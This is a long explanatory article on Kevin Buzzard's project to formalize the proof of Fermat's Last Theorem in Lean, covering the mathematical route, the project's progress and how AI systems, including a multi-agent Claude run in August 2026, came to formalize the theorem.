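# Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, and what AI has done to it

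## What does the project set out to prove, and by what route?

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when the exponent n is 3 or more. Pierre de Fermat proposed it in 1637. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993 and completed it with Richard Taylor in 1994, and number theorists have long accepted it. Since October 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a former student of Taylor's, has led a project to write a modern version of the proof in a form a computer can check.

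Mathematicians call this kind of writing formalization. A proof in a journal is prose for experts that skips steps and cites other papers. In a formal proof, every definition, statement and inference is code. Buzzard's project uses Lean, a free programming language that is also a proof assistant. Its kernel, a small core program, checks each proof against the rules of logic. Volunteers write and review Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Buzzard reported in *On the ingredients for Fermat* (2024) that Mathlib then covered most of an undergraduate mathematics degree and some master's material.

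In Lean, a person can state a theorem before proving it by typing "sorry" where the proof should go. Others can then build on the theorem while Lean keeps flagging the gap. A theorem is "sorry-free" when its proof and every result it relies on have no such gaps. Large projects divide the labour using a blueprint, a readable account of the whole argument with a graph showing which results depend on which. A volunteer picks a result from the graph, reads the prose proof and translates it into Lean. If the code compiles, Buzzard can accept it without worrying whether a stranger has misunderstood the mathematics.

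The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funds the work until September 2029 through grant EP/Y022904/1, according to Imperial College London's project page, *Fermat's Last Theorem*. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard put the sum at £1 million over five years. He promised the EPSRC a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that assumes only theorems known by the end of the 1980s, rather than a complete proof. He also undertook to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and, in his words "perhaps most importantly", to build a document in which people can explore the modern proof.

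Buzzard is 99.9% sure of the proof, and says most of his colleagues are 100% sure, so he does not expect the project to settle whether the theorem is true. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) gave four reasons for going ahead anyway. The project tests what systems like Lean can do. It adds mathematics from the Langlands program to Lean; the program is a set of largely open conjectures that connect the symmetries of algebraic numbers to highly symmetric functions called automorphic forms. The project could also make the proof interactive. Finally, part of him wants to check that everything is in order, though he told his audience not to take this reason too seriously.

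The Langlands reason best explains why Buzzard chose this theorem, which he calls useless in itself. In 2024 he described going to the London Number Theory Seminar every week and hearing results that nobody could state in Lean, because the objects had not been defined there. Anyone who contributes a definition must also prove the basic facts that make it usable, so people tend to write definitions only when a project requires them, and a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem requires a great many. *A Lean formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Buzzard, 2023) gave an older list of motives, which also included the value of Lean code as training data for AI and the fact that Fermat's was the only theorem still unformalized on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100.

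### From a supposed solution to a Galois representation

The proof is by contradiction, and every known proof starts the same way. The steps here follow the project's blueprint, *Towards a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, from Imperial College London.

Suppose aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n > 2. If n has an odd prime factor p, then n = kp for some k, and aᵏ, bᵏ and cᵏ form a solution with exponent p. Otherwise n is a power of 2 and so a multiple of 4, which gives a solution with exponent 4 in the same way. Fermat ruled out exponent 4 and Euler ruled out exponent 3. Mathlib already contains both proofs, so only primes p of 5 or more remain. After dividing out common factors and allowing negative numbers, we can swap terms and signs so that b is even and a leaves remainder 3 on division by 4.

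From these numbers one builds the Frey curve,

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

It is an elliptic curve, a curve given by setting y² equal to a cubic in x with three different roots. Yves Hellegouarch had looked at such curves earlier. In 1984, according to Sutherland's MIT lecture notes, Gerhard Frey suggested that this one could not be "modular", a property that every elliptic curve over the rationals was conjectured to have. The curve is odd because the roots of its cubic are 0, aᵖ and −bᵖ, so the gaps between them are aᵖ, bᵖ and cᵖ, all perfect p-th powers.

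Points on an elliptic curve can be added, using a rule that makes three points on a straight line sum to zero. There are p² points P for which adding p copies of P gives zero. Their coordinates are algebraic numbers, and they form a two-dimensional space over the integers modulo p. A symmetry of the algebraic numbers is a rearrangement that preserves addition and multiplication. Any such symmetry also rearranges these p² points and preserves their addition, so its effect on them can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix with entries modulo p. For the Frey curve, this map from symmetries to matrices is called the Galois representation, written ρ.

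Because of those p-th powers, ρ has unusually little ramification. Every Galois representation modulo p has an associated number field, and a prime "ramifies" in a number field if it picks up repeated factors there. One would expect ramification at every prime that divides abc, but ρ can ramify only at 2 and p, and at p the ramification takes a mild form called "flat". The project calls a representation "hardly ramified" if it meets these conditions, plus one on its determinant and one on its behaviour at 2. As a toy version of why so little ramification is suspicious, the blueprint gives an old theorem of Minkowski, which states that the only number field with no ramification at all is the rational numbers.

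### Why ρ cannot split

The contradiction will be that ρ is both irreducible and reducible. A representation like ρ is reducible if some line through the origin of the two-dimensional space of points stays in place under every symmetry, and irreducible otherwise.

Irreducibility follows from Barry Mazur's 1977 theorem that an elliptic curve over the rationals has at most 16 rational points of finite order. The Frey curve already has four such points, the point at infinity and the three points where y = 0. If ρ were reducible, a little more work shows that the Frey curve, or a close relative of it, would also have a rational point of order p. Together with the four points, this would give at least 4p rational points of finite order. Since p is at least 5, that is at least 20, which exceeds Mazur's limit, so ρ is irreducible.

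For p = 3 the same count gives only 12, which Mazur's theorem permits. Exponent 3 therefore needs its own proof, as Buzzard pointed out in an online exchange (Rodriguez, Brasca and Buzzard, 2023).

### The 1995 ending

It remains to show that ρ is reducible. Wiles and Taylor did this with modular forms, functions of a complex variable with so much symmetry that few of them exist. Each has a weight and a level, two whole numbers that determine its symmetries, and the forms of a given weight and level make up a finite-dimensional space. Some modular forms give rise to Galois representations, which are then called modular.

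Wiles and Taylor–Wiles showed that the Frey curve would have to be modular. They started from its points of order 3, where a theorem of Langlands and Tunnell supplies modularity. Their main innovation, a modularity lifting theorem, then extended modularity from the representation on these points to the whole curve. Where 3 did not work, they used the points of order 5. Since ρ comes from the curve, it is modular too, with a level that may be divisible by many primes. Ribet's theorem removes the primes at which ρ is so well behaved, leaving weight 2 and level 2. But an irreducible ρ would need a nonzero cusp form, a modular form that vanishes at the edges of its domain, and there are none of weight 2 and level 2. Anthropic's Claude formalized this same ending in August 2026.

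### The modern ending

Buzzard instead asked Taylor for the cleanest proof available in the 2020s, ideally with as little analysis as possible, partly because Mathlib is stronger in algebra and partly because he prefers algebra. Taylor's answer draws on the work of Chandrashekhar Khare and Jean-Pierre Wintenberger, who proved Serre's conjecture, a broad statement about which representations modulo p are modular. Fermat's Last Theorem needs only a small part of it. The claim in Imperial College London's blueprint is that every hardly ramified representation modulo a prime p ≥ 3 is reducible, whether or not it comes from an elliptic curve.

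Suppose ρ is hardly ramified and irreducible. The proof first lifts ρ from matrices modulo p to matrices with p-adic entries, which amounts to working modulo p, p², p³ and so on all at once. The lift is still hardly ramified. The proof then places the lift in a compatible family, which has a q-adic representation for every odd prime q. Each prime r has a distinguished symmetry, its Frobenius element, and "compatible" means that, for all but a few r, the matrices of this element have the same characteristic polynomial throughout the family.

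So one can move from the p-adic representation to the 3-adic one. Estimates that Jean-Marc Fontaine published in 1985, together with lower bounds on the discriminants of number fields, show that the 3-adic representation must be built from two one-dimensional pieces, and that the characteristic polynomial of the Frobenius element at r must be (X − 1)(X − r). By compatibility, this element has the same characteristic polynomial in the p-adic representation. The Brauer–Nesbitt theorem then implies that ρ is reducible, which contradicts Mazur's result.

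The lifting and the compatible family both depend on modular forms. The first step is to prove that ρ is *potentially* modular, meaning that it becomes modular when the rational numbers are replaced by some larger number field F. A theorem of Laurent Moret-Bailly provides such a field and a helper elliptic curve over it. The Galois symmetries over F act on the helper curve's points of order p in the same way as on the Frey curve's. The helper curve's points of order q, for some other prime q, give a representation that older theorems show to be modular. A modularity lifting theorem then shows that the whole helper curve is modular, and therefore that ρ is modular over F. Applying the lifting theorem again, to the p-adic lift of ρ, is a step towards constructing the compatible family.

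The lift must not introduce ramification at new primes, or the estimates at 3 would no longer apply. Ravi Ramakrishna's method for lifting representations, from the late 1990s, had to allow ramification at auxiliary primes. Frank Calegari's survey, *Reciprocity in the Langlands program since Fermat's Last Theorem* (2021), describes how Khare and Wintenberger avoided this extra ramification.

The modern ending avoids both Langlands–Tunnell and Ribet's theorem, but it still depends on analysis through cyclic base change, which moves automorphic forms from one number field to a larger one, and the Jacquet–Langlands correspondence, which matches automorphic forms of two different kinds. Buzzard knows of no proof that avoids cyclic base change or Mazur's work. In an earlier survey, *Potential modularity* (2011), he similarly judged that a full proof still required a huge amount of algebra and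 geometry and a lot of hard analysis.

### What the project proves and what it assumes

In 2024 no written reference for this route existed. Buzzard has since taught it in a lecture course at Imperial, and by April 2026 he had reduced Fermat's Last Theorem to statements from the 1980s plus one modularity lifting theorem. The project takes results from the 1980s as given, and *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, a newer edition of the plan, sets the exact cut-off at publication by 31 December 1989. Moret-Bailly's theorem meets that cut-off by a few months.

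| Ingredient | What it does in the proof | Until 2029 the project |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction to prime exponents and the Frey curve | Turns a solution into ρ | proves it |
| Mazur's theorem (1977) | Makes ρ irreducible | assumes it |
| Moret-Bailly's theorem (1989) | Supplies the field F and the helper curve | assumes it |
| Cyclic base change, Jacquet–Langlands | Move automorphic forms between settings | assumes them |
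| Galois representations of Hilbert modular forms | Link automorphic forms to matrices | assumes them |
| Fontaine's estimates (1985) | Settle the case at 3 | assumes them |
| Modularity lifting theorem | Carries modularity upwards | proves it |
| Hardly ramified lift and compatible family | Lead from p to 3 | proves them |

The central result the project has to prove is the modularity lifting theorem. Roughly, it says that, over a suitable number field, if a representation modulo p is modular and irreducible in a strong sense, then every p-adic lift of it that meets the right ramification conditions is also modular. The proof compares a ring R, which encodes all the lifts that meet these conditions, with a ring T, which encodes those that come from automorphic forms. If R = T, all of these lifts are modular. Mazur and Jacques Tilouine conjectured equalities of this kind, and Wiles proved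 many crucial cases.

The version that the project needs works over fields F of even degree, because the relevant automorphic forms can then be defined as functions on a finite set, without using analysis. Experts know how to prove this version, but the exact proof may not be in print, so formalizing this part also means writing the proof down. *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* mentions a 2006 theorem of Taylor's that comes close but makes a stronger assumption about how p behaves in F, so it relies instead on a course that Taylor gave at Stanford in 2018.

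Mazur's theorem is one of the results the project assumes. Buzzard has stated it in Lean without a proof, and the rest of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can use it as if it were proved. Anyone can add the missing proof later, in a separate project or with another grant, without changing the rest.

Without such a line, the job would be far bigger. Buzzard puts the papers of Wiles and Taylor–Wiles at around 150 pages (Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that* gives about 130) and a full proof at 2,000 to 3,000. Most of the additional pages are in the works they cite; Mazur's paper alone is 150 pages. To attach a Galois representation to an automorphic form, a number theorist can cite papers from the 1980s, but a complete Lean proof must contain everything those papers depend on: class field theory, moduli spaces of abelian varieties, Shimura varieties,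 and étale cohomology. When Buzzard wrote his proposal in 2023, a typical formalization covered a few hundred pages at most.

One weak point of the reduction is the wording of its assumptions. Anything follows from a false assumption, so one misstated theorem on the list could make the final result worthless without Lean detecting it. In October 2025, Buzzard (2025) posted Lean statements about the Frey curve, with several proofs still missing, in *Hardly ramified representations*, a thread on the project's discussion board. He then reread his code and noticed that one of the statements was false, an error Lean's kernel could not have caught. The code had picked out only the points of order p with rational coordinates, but it needed all those with algebraic coordinates. In the same thread, a contributor, Stepan Nesterov, objected to an argument about the 3-adic case in notes from Taylor's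 course and drafted a replacement. Neither mistake threatens the theorem.

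## How far had people got by summer 2026, and what did Buzzard expect of AI?

The project's first setback came from the published literature. In the summer of 2024, shortly before the grant began, Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández were writing the theory of divided powers in Lean. Many formulas contain the fraction xⁿ/n!, but some rings do not allow division by n!. *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (2025) explains that a divided power structure replaces these fractions with a family of maps that obey the same rules. The modern proof needs these structures for crystalline cohomology, a theory that geometers in Paris developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

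In 1965 Norbert Roby showed how to build the most general ring with divided powers, but one of his lemmas turned out to be false. Buzzard's post *Fermat's Last Theorem — how it's going* (December 2024) traced the error to a misquotation. Roby had proved in 1963 that building the ring and then changing its coefficients gives the same result as changing the coefficients first. When he applied this, he forgot the change on one side. No expert thought the theory was in danger, but somebody still had to supply a proof. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, found another proof in an appendix to a book by Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus. Ogus then told Buzzard over lunch that the appendix also had several errors, which he thought he could fix. By December 2024 Buzzard understood that de Frutos-Fernández and Chambert-Loir had fixed the problem on paper. The Lean version took longer. A year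 later, in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra* (2025), the pair reported about 10,500 new lines of code but had not yet finished this step.

For most of 2025 Buzzard and several collaborators worked on formalizing a theorem that a certain space of automorphic forms is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians have known a proof since the 1960s, so the project could have assumed the theorem. Buzzard formalized it anyway because he wanted some of the objects in the proof in Mathlib. By April 2026 the proof was sorry-free and the team was moving the main definitions into Mathlib.

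Buzzard gave eleven lectures on the whole route in 2026, and in April he said that nothing in it particularly worried him. His PhD student Andrew Yang had proved the abstract algebra behind R = T within the project's first two months, and he or Yang would start on the modularity lifting theorem next. Buzzard also planned a "top-down" blueprint, which would begin with Fermat's Last Theorem and let readers unfold each statement into simpler ones. About 30 people had contributed at the start. When Buzzard spoke to Science News in 2026, the project had accepted code from just over 60.

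The remaining work was more technical, and Buzzard thought a human contributor would probably need to be at least a PhD student in number theory. He asked his audience whether a contributor could be a machine. Logos Research, a technology company, funded a workshop on the project in London from 6 to 10 July 2026, and proposed using AI to formalize the prerequisites and perhaps some of the main proof.

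### Buzzard on AI, 2023 to early 2026

When Buzzard wrote his grant proposal in 2023, autoformalization (using AI to translate written mathematics into Lean) looked like a hard problem with key ingredients missing. ChatGPT was beginning to write Python, but the internet held billions of lines of Python and only millions of lines of Lean. And nobody had what Buzzard called a "Rosetta stone", a large collection of ordinary mathematical statements paired with their Lean translations.

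In January 2024, Buzzard wrote in *Lean in 2024* that language models were essentially useless to him as a working mathematician. He had just tried LeanCopilot, a tool trained on Mathlib, on his undergraduate exercises. It solved a good number of them, sometimes in a completely different way from his own solutions. He wondered whether later versions might help with Fermat, since the grant ran until 2029 and nobody knew what language models could do by then.

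At this stage Buzzard talked more about what the project could do for AI. In his December 2024 post, he wrote that AI might transform mathematics and that Lean might be part of that. If both happened, computers would be better able to help number theorists because they would have the modern definitions in a usable form. His more practical argument, for colleagues who did not care about formalization for its own sake, was that teaching machines human arguments is a crucial step towards machines finding their own. Lean's page on the project similarly promotes the finished proof to organizations as high-quality training data.

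Buzzard's own tests in early 2025 did not encourage him. He asked four language models for the dimension of the space of modular forms of level Γ₀(5¹⁰⁰) and weight 3¹⁰⁰. The answer is zero because the weight is odd, but all four used the standard formula, which covers only even weights and gives a gigantic number. In *Think of a number: an update* (2025) he guessed that a researcher who asked a model twenty questions might get one useful remark back, which he still found exciting. He had seen progress in autoformalization but did not know whether it would scale. As a test he suggested the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to some 10,000 pages.

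The first result that made people reconsider came in September 2025, when Math Inc, a start-up, used an AI system called Gauss to finish formalizing a strong form of the prime number theorem. Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich had worked on the formalization for 18 months, and progress had slowed. Gauss completed it in three weeks. Auguste Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, announced the result to the Lean community and said the company wanted to "massively accelerate formalization efforts". Early replies included congratulations and a remark about the "monster proof bodies".

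Buzzard remained doubtful about AI, telling Science News that he had not yet seen an advance that would help him in his work. But he wondered whether autoformalization could one day "eat the literature", and conceded that within five years some tool might be able to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem quickly.

### The April 2026 talk

By the time Buzzard spoke in Exeter on 8 April 2026, there was much more to explain away. He went through three projects from the previous month.

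| What the AI system formalized | Who ran it | Lean code | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal sphere packing in 24 dimensions | Math Inc | 200,000 lines | about a week | not given |
| Two research-level lemmas from First Proof, with AI-generated proofs | Archon group, Beijing | 12,000 lines | 4 days | $2,000 |
| Darij Grinberg's 700-page textbook on algebraic combinatorics | Fabian Gloeckle and Meta, with 13,000 Claude Opus agents | 130,000 lines | a week | $100,000 |

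For comparison, Mathlib then had about 2.25 million lines, which had taken people eight and a half years to write. The sphere-packing result was part of the work that won Maryna Viazovska a Fields Medal in 2022.

The textbook is the most useful case for a forecast because its length is known. Formalizing it cost about $140 a page, which Buzzard rounded up to $200. At the same rates, formalizing the 2,000 to 3,000 pages of a full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, well below his £1 million grant, and take three or four weeks. Buzzard joked that he could spend the EPSRC's money on a round-the-world cruise, come back in 2028, formalize the whole proof in a week with whatever tools existed by then, and deliver far more than he had promised.

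He did not believe it, because he thought the successes had been carefully chosen. Companies need to show that their software works, so they pick targets that look impressive and are within reach. He was not singling out AI companies, since people who formalized proofs by hand had done the same since the start of the century, with the four colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and the odd order theorem. The proofs are long and famous, but the theorems are about graphs, spheres and finite groups, and a first-year undergraduate can understand their statements.

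Buzzard thought the AI successes all involved easy definitions. The prime number theorem can be explained to a schoolchild. The First Proof questions concerned polynomials, graphs and matrices. The definitions in Grinberg's book take a line or two. Sphere packing requires a notion of volume in 24 dimensions, which Mathlib has, and the Leech lattice, which can be defined by listing 24 vectors and taking all their whole-number combinations. In every case Mathlib already had the definitions, or a competent person could write them quickly.

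Fermat's Last Theorem is different. Buzzard listed some of what a full proof needs and Mathlib lacked:

- automorphic forms for GL₂ (the group of invertible 2 × 2 matrices) and its close relatives;
- Shimura varieties, which are geometric spaces with a great deal of arithmetic structure, and their canonical models;
- L² cohomology;
- the complex manifold that belongs to a smooth scheme over the complex numbers.

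A definition in Lean is just code. The natural numbers take two lines to define, but the definition of a Riemannian manifold took the Mathlib community months of thought, experiment and review. The hard part is choosing a form that later theorems can use. Most items on Buzzard's list are needed only to prove the older theorems that his project assumes.

He had given a second reason for caution in October 2025, in *Formal or not formal?*. If a language model leaves out one condition of a definition, the code will probably still compile, and everything proved with that definition will be about the wrong object. He also thought that models wrote poor, unidiomatic Lean, which would cause trouble as more code came to depend on it. He had been reading recent issues of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, to see which definitions Lean needed before anyone could state the main results.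 Lean lacked definitions of Calabi–Yau varieties, algebraic stacks and automorphic representations. He wrote that his group would supply such definitions by hand until somebody found a better way.

The two reasons are not equally strong for a complete proof. Its final statement mentions only whole numbers, so a reader has very little to check. A wrong definition partway through might make the proof fail, but if Lean accepts the proof, Fermat's Last Theorem is still proved. Wrong definitions are more dangerous in Buzzard's reduction of the theorem to results from the 1980s, because they could change what the reduction assumes. So the main obstacle to an AI system proving the whole theorem was finding definitions good enough for proving hard theorems.

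Buzzard had tried a small experiment. He asked an AI system to formalize the definition of Hilbert modular forms, a generalization of modular forms that his proof needs. The first attempt was wrong. He complained, and the second was less wrong. The third was nearly right, but by then he thought it would be easier to write the definition himself. Three attempts at a single definition are thin evidence and can be read either way, though the system did improve each time an expert told it what was wrong. The day before the talk, Bin Dong had asked him how a machine might play the expert's part, which Buzzard thought was an interesting question.

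### Two challenges and a forecast

For people who expected AI to finish Fermat, Buzzard set two challenges. He said that every known proof of the theorem needs both.

One was to autoformalize Mazur's theorem, which his own project assumes. The proof relies on integral models of modular curves (versions of the curves that still make sense modulo a prime), which Mathlib did not have.

The other was a definition of moduli spaces of PEL abelian varieties. An abelian variety is a higher-dimensional generalization of an elliptic curve, and "PEL" stands for polarization, endomorphisms and level structure, three kinds of extra data one can attach to it. Each point of such a moduli space represents one abelian variety with its data. Buzzard wanted these spaces defined as algebraic varieties over a number field, along with the universal abelian variety, the family whose member over each point is the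 variety that point represents. He expected this to be "extremely hard-won", since any proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also requires hard theorems about these spaces.

He set autoformalizers a smaller task of the same kind in *Jacobian of a compact Riemann surface (Buzzard challenge)*. The Lean file leaves even the definition of the genus, roughly the number of holes in the surface, as a `sorry` (a placeholder), so a solver has to supply definitions as well as proofs.

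In April Buzzard was still confident that by 2029 the project would reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s, but he could not see a path to formalizing the whole proof by then. He added that AI optimists would say it would all be done within a year, and that he did not know when things would change. He had wavered even on the smaller goal, telling Science News that the work behind a January milestone, presumably the finite-dimensionality theorem, had made him doubt the five-year timetable.

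### The optimists

Math Inc planned to formalize the whole theorem, and one of its employees had teased Buzzard on Twitter about his scepticism. Buzzard replied in the talk that he had never stopped laughing but reserved the right to stop later.

Christian Szegedy of Math Inc, who had earlier co-led Elon Musk's company xAI, made the boldest of the optimists' predictions. He told Science News that AI would become superhuman at mathematics in 2026, solving problems that people cannot. He also expected AI to overtake people at formalizing proofs, and then to produce proofs from scratch. Mathematicians would be left to steer towards the questions they care about.

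This prediction needs independent support because it came from someone who sells the product, and the speed of change provided a fair amount. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a guest post on Buzzard's blog from late 2025, Boris Alexeev described how quickly his methods had gone out of date. In 2022 Thomas Bloom and Bhavik Mehta had needed about half a year to formalize Bloom's solution to one of Paul Erdős's problems. By late 2025 Alexeev could choose a solved problem, have ChatGPT write out the solution, and pass it to Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, which returned a Lean proof within hours. He had done this successfully about ten times. Twice in a few months, a new tool had replaced what had seemed to him the best way for a novice to work.

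The same post gives some support to Buzzard's worry about definitions. Alexeev found mistranslated statements more often than he had expected. In one, somebody had written m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0, and the error was discovered only when Aristotle, an AI system, disproved the statement as written.

The definitions gap might also be smaller than it looks. In February 2026 Buzzard asked on the Lean community's Zulip chat whether it was naive to think that fewer than 1,000 new definitions would open up essentially all of modern mathematics to Lean. Thomas Browning, a postdoc in his group, thought the estimate of supporting definitions per entry was too low. Even if the true figure is several thousand, a large team of AI agents could work through that many, provided they can write definitions at all.

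### May to July 2026

Over the next three months, Buzzard's views changed considerably in response to events he described in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a 20 July post on his Xena blog.

On 20 May ChatGPT disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Its argument relied on a deep theorem of Golod and Shafarevich from the 1960s. Within a week the company Logical Intelligence had autoformalized the paper, but the formal version assumed that theorem without proving it. Proving the theorem takes more than 100 pages and requires large parts of global class field theory, which describes certain extensions of number fields. Buzzard had helped run a summer school on formalizing class field theory in 2025. A year later his student Edison Xie had nearly finished the easier, local half, but the global half had seemed out of reach.

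On 26 June Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, announced a complete formalization with no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics. He had steered OpenAI's new model Sol, which wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean, about half the size of Mathlib, in three weeks. Buzzard ran the code and found some of it horrible and some decent, but it did prove hard theorems of global class field theory. He wrote that this was perhaps when the penny dropped, and that he now thought large AI-generated developments of mathematics were "inevitable".

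This result counted against Buzzard's April argument more than any earlier result had. A complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has to include class field theory, and nobody had prepared it in Mathlib. An AI system had built a large modern theory to prove a statement about points in the plane. It had not built Shimura varieties or moduli spaces of abelian varieties, so his second challenge remained unmet.

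At the July workshop, Buzzard tried AI on the theory of finite flat group schemes, which his proof needed. A group scheme is a group described by polynomial equations, and finite flat ones make precise the "flat" condition at p on the Frey curve's Galois representation. Buzzard gave some classic papers to ChatGPT and Anthropic's model Fable and had them write an exposition together. He read it and passed it to Logos. On the first day of the workshop, Logos reported that its tool had found a counterexample to one of the claims. The exposition had described a standard construction incorrectly, and Buzzard had missed the mistake. He was struck that the tool had proved the argument wrong, rather than just failing to follow it.

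The day after the workshop ended, a correspondent sent Buzzard a 12-page argument from Sol about the same kind of object. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity. Alexander Grothendieck had asked about 60 years earlier whether the analogous rule holds for group schemes, and Sol had found a group scheme of order 4 for which it fails. Buzzard, who had once spent a week on the question, refused to read AI-written mathematics in prose and asked for a proof in Lean. Four hours later he had one, 1,076 lines long and written by Fable. He confirmed in less than five minutes that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib and said what it should, and that the proof compiled.

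## How did Claude formalize the whole theorem in eleven days, and what was checked?

Four weeks after the London workshop ended, a small team at Anthropic set Claude to work on the whole of Fermat's Last Theorem. The run began in the early hours of 7 August 2026 and ended at 10 pm New York time on 17 August. Anthropic announced the proof on 4 September.

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds formalization tools, wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on the theorem. Several early attempts failed. According to Anthropic's announcement, the agents did well at first, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the lines in the finished proof, not counting boilerplate, come from these attempts. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform Peng and his collaborators had built for many agents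 to share.

### A graph of statements

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why it doesn't work to divide a large proof among agents by giving them a set of Lean files full of sorries to fill in. When someone changes a lemma, Lean has to recompile everything that depends on it, and agents who edit the same files get in each other's way.

Prove2Me therefore keeps statements apart from proofs. Each statement has a "card" with a description in ordinary language and Lean code that ends in a `sorry`. Nobody can edit the statement once it is published. To prove it, an agent submits a separate file containing a theorem of exactly the same form, with no `sorry` and no new axioms. An agent can also show that a statement is false by submitting a proof of its negation.

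A proof may use other cards, including ones that nobody has proved yet. If theorem A follows from B and C, an agent can write that deduction immediately. B and C then become separate jobs for other agents, who never need to compile A. Once both have proofs, the platform marks A as proved. Repeating this produces a graph with Fermat's Last Theorem at the top, and the open cards at its edges are the remaining work. Before posting a new statement, agents search the cards' plain-language descriptions for an existing statement they can reuse.

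DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind the platform, presents the result as evidence that an agent's working environment matters as much as the model. That conclusion rests on a before-and-after comparison by people who built the environment. Chen and colleagues are more careful about their own earlier projects, which used newer models as well as the new platform. They say their data cannot separate the two effects.

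### The run

Dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel. They ran on an internal, general-purpose model that Anthropic considers roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and they produced about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The only Lean or mathematics that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. They sometimes offered encouragement or commented on priorities, as when Peng wrote "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

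The agents followed the older ending of the proof, as Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor set it out in 1995. The dates below come from Anthropic's timeline, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

| August 2026 | What Claude proved |
|---|---|
| 7th | The existence of the auxiliary primes that the modularity lifting argument uses |
| 8th | Mazur's theorem for points of order 19; Wiles's switch from the prime 3 to the prime 5 |
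| 11th | The Frey curve's Galois representation is irreducible |
| 14th | The central step of Ribet's theorem |
| 17th, 11:05 am | The Langlands–Tunnell theorem, in the case needed |
| 17th, 10:00 pm | The last open statement, which completed Ribet's theorem, modularity lifting and Fermat's Last Theorem |

Claude proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them. Their proof files also contain about 533,000 small lemmas. The whole proof is about 13 million lines of Lean, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate, and is more than five times the size of Mathlib.

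An agent can waste days trying to prove a false statement, and any proof that relies on that statement is wasted too. So before an agent worked on a card, other agents usually checked that the card's statement was true as written. On 8 August, for example, a statement about points of order 19 depended on the rational solutions of y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15. Claude checked that with x = 5, both sides equal 90 when y is 9 or −10, and relied on a published classification to rule out other solutions.

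Reviewers made mistakes too. On the last evening, about an hour and a half before the end, one agent objected to a lemma that another had passed. The lemma's argument inferred F = G from r·F = r·G, where F and G are maps into an abelian variety. This step is invalid because F and G could differ by a fixed point that gives zero when added to itself r times. The agent that had passed the lemma rechecked its reasoning, found the error and decided to post a correction. That morning, another false lemma had passed review because the reviewer had argued one case instead of computing it. A second agent did the computation and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to write a proof.

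Claude chose most of the excerpts in Anthropic's timeline, and Anthropic did not independently verify the mathematics in them, so readers can't infer from them how often reviews went wrong. The reviews saved time, but the correctness of the final theorem does not depend on them, because Lean still has to check a proof of every lemma.

### Mazur's theorem

The most informative milestone is one Buzzard set as a challenge in April. On the morning of 11 August, the estimate in the agents' shared plan for the rest of Mazur's argument was still "1–3 weeks".

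The argument concerns the modular curve X₀(p), whose points represent elliptic curves with a chosen subgroup of order p. X₀(p) also has two cusps, special points where the elliptic curve degenerates. Suppose a Frey curve, or a close relative of it, had a rational point of order p. This would give a rational point x on X₀(p) that reduces to one cusp modulo 3 and to the other cusp modulo a different prime.

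Mazur worked in a group built from X₀(p), called the Eisenstein quotient, and proved that it has only finitely many rational points. These points stay distinct modulo a suitable prime. Since x agrees with the first cusp modulo 3, the two have the same image in this group. Since x agrees with the second cusp modulo the other prime, those two also have the same image, so the images of the two cusps must be equal. But the difference between the cusps in this group has order equal to the numerator of (p − 1)/12 in lowest terms. This numerator is 5 for p = 11, 4 for p = 17, and more than 1 for every larger prime, so in these cases the images are different and x cannot exist. For p = 13 the numerator is 1, and the argument fails.

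Early on 11 August, Claude was stuck on a step that required classifying line bundles on X₀(p) modulo p, where the curve becomes two lines glued together at finitely many points. Claude replaced the geometric method it had been trying with an algebraic one due to John Milnor. Away from one point on each line, the bundle is a copy of the polynomials in one variable, so describing it only requires a nonzero number at each gluing point that specifies how the two copies match.

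At about 3:30 pm the agents cut their estimate to "days to ≈a week". At about 9:40 pm the platform marked the finiteness theorem as proved, and the irreducibility of the Frey curve's representation was settled that evening. Five hours later, after a human reviewer's remark, Claude reread the finished statements to work out which of Mazur's arguments it had followed. It had followed the one from his 1977 paper, not the 1978 argument that Claude believed people usually cite.

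The agents also overestimated how long other steps would take. On 16 August Claude finished part of the Langlands–Tunnell argument in two hours and sixteen minutes, after another agent had estimated it would take "weeks". Claude said it was quick because a proof it had written on the Friday already contained the hard part "in disguise".

### What the proof took from earlier work

According to Buzzard's September post on Xena, Claude's work on Mazur rules out points of order p on Frey curves only for p ≥ 17, so the new argument proves Fermat's Last Theorem only for those exponents. Alex Best, Christopher Birkbeck, Riccardo Brasca, Eric Rodriguez and others had already covered the smaller odd primes (3, 5, 7, 11 and 13) in Lean by formalizing Ernst Kummer's nineteenth-century proof for "regular" primes.

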